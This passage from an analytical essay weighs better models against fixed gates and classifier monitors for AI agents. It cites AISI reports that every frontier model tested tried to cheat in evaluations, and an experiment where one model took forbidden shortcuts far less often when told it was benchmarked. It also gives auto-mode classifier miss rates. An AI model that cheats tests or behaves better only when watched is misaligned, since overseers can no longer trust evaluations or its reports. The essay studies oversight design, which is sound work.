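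These rates don't show that cheating disappears as capability grows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such a trend in its cybersecurity tests and found none. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat, and that the rate depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its results as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It adds that more capable models could do more damage when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. The first premise therefore seems to hold for errors that developers deliberately train against, but greater capability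 alone doesn't seem to make it hold for every error.

Low rates in a test may not carry over to ordinary use either. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Results also vary with the choice of tasks. On peralice's own tests, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, whereas Gray Swan measured the same rate for both. An operator that removed a layer because of one low score would be relying heavily on the scenarios used in that test.

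### A guarantee of another kind

Defenders of layers can reply that a layer can impose a limit that holds whatever the model does, and that no improvement to the model can do this. The bound Wan and colleagues derived for a suitable gate doesn't depend on the agent. If the airline's gate checks every refund against a $500 limit and applies the rule correctly, no model behind it can issue a larger refund. The airline can confirm this without 22 million trials by inspecting the rule and testing that every route to a refund passes through the gate.

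This reply holds for fixed rules but not for every layer. In auto mode, users can write rules that forbid particular commands, and these apply before a classifier sees an action. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use such rules to ban the most dangerous commands, including those that delete whole folders. The classifier is a language model with a measured miss rate. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks, but it can fail to recognize that an action would do so. Because the agent and the classifier can both make mistakes, adding a classifier can greatly reduce the number of errors that get through, but it sets no firm limit.

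The refund limit wouldn't stop the agent from paying $400 to the wrong customer, but a better model might avoid that mistake without a rule against it. Fixed rules are most useful for the few actions whose harm would be too great to rely on a test result, while the model's quality matters most for the many small errors that nobody can list in advance.

### Longer runs without supervision

The fourth premise concerns what operators do once they trust a system, and it applies to a trusted layer as much as to a trusted model. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says staff no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

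In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands and the testers let through 86%. If those rates held in practice, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before as many got through as with manual approval. The time between interruptions has grown ninefold, but it doesn't measure the total amount of work. The number of pull requests, a rough guide to that total, was only 25% higher among adopters. On these figures, harmful actions should still have fallen considerably.

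However, each failure may have become more severe. If an agent misreads its instructions at 10 p.m., everything it does until 5 a.m. may build on the mistake, whereas a developer who was stopping to approve commands might have noticed it within minutes. The tester study can't measure this because it covered single commands, not whether people notice a run drifting off course. In Srivastava's terms, the layer lowers the chance that a failure causes harm, while a longer run can make the harm more severe.

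Some users already limit this risk by the kind of work they delegate. The Nuro engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, and the manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The airline could test how long its own agent should run alone by planting the same errors in runs that staff check every hour and in runs they check only the next morning. It would assign requests to the two groups at random and compare the cost of the damage by the time someone notices.
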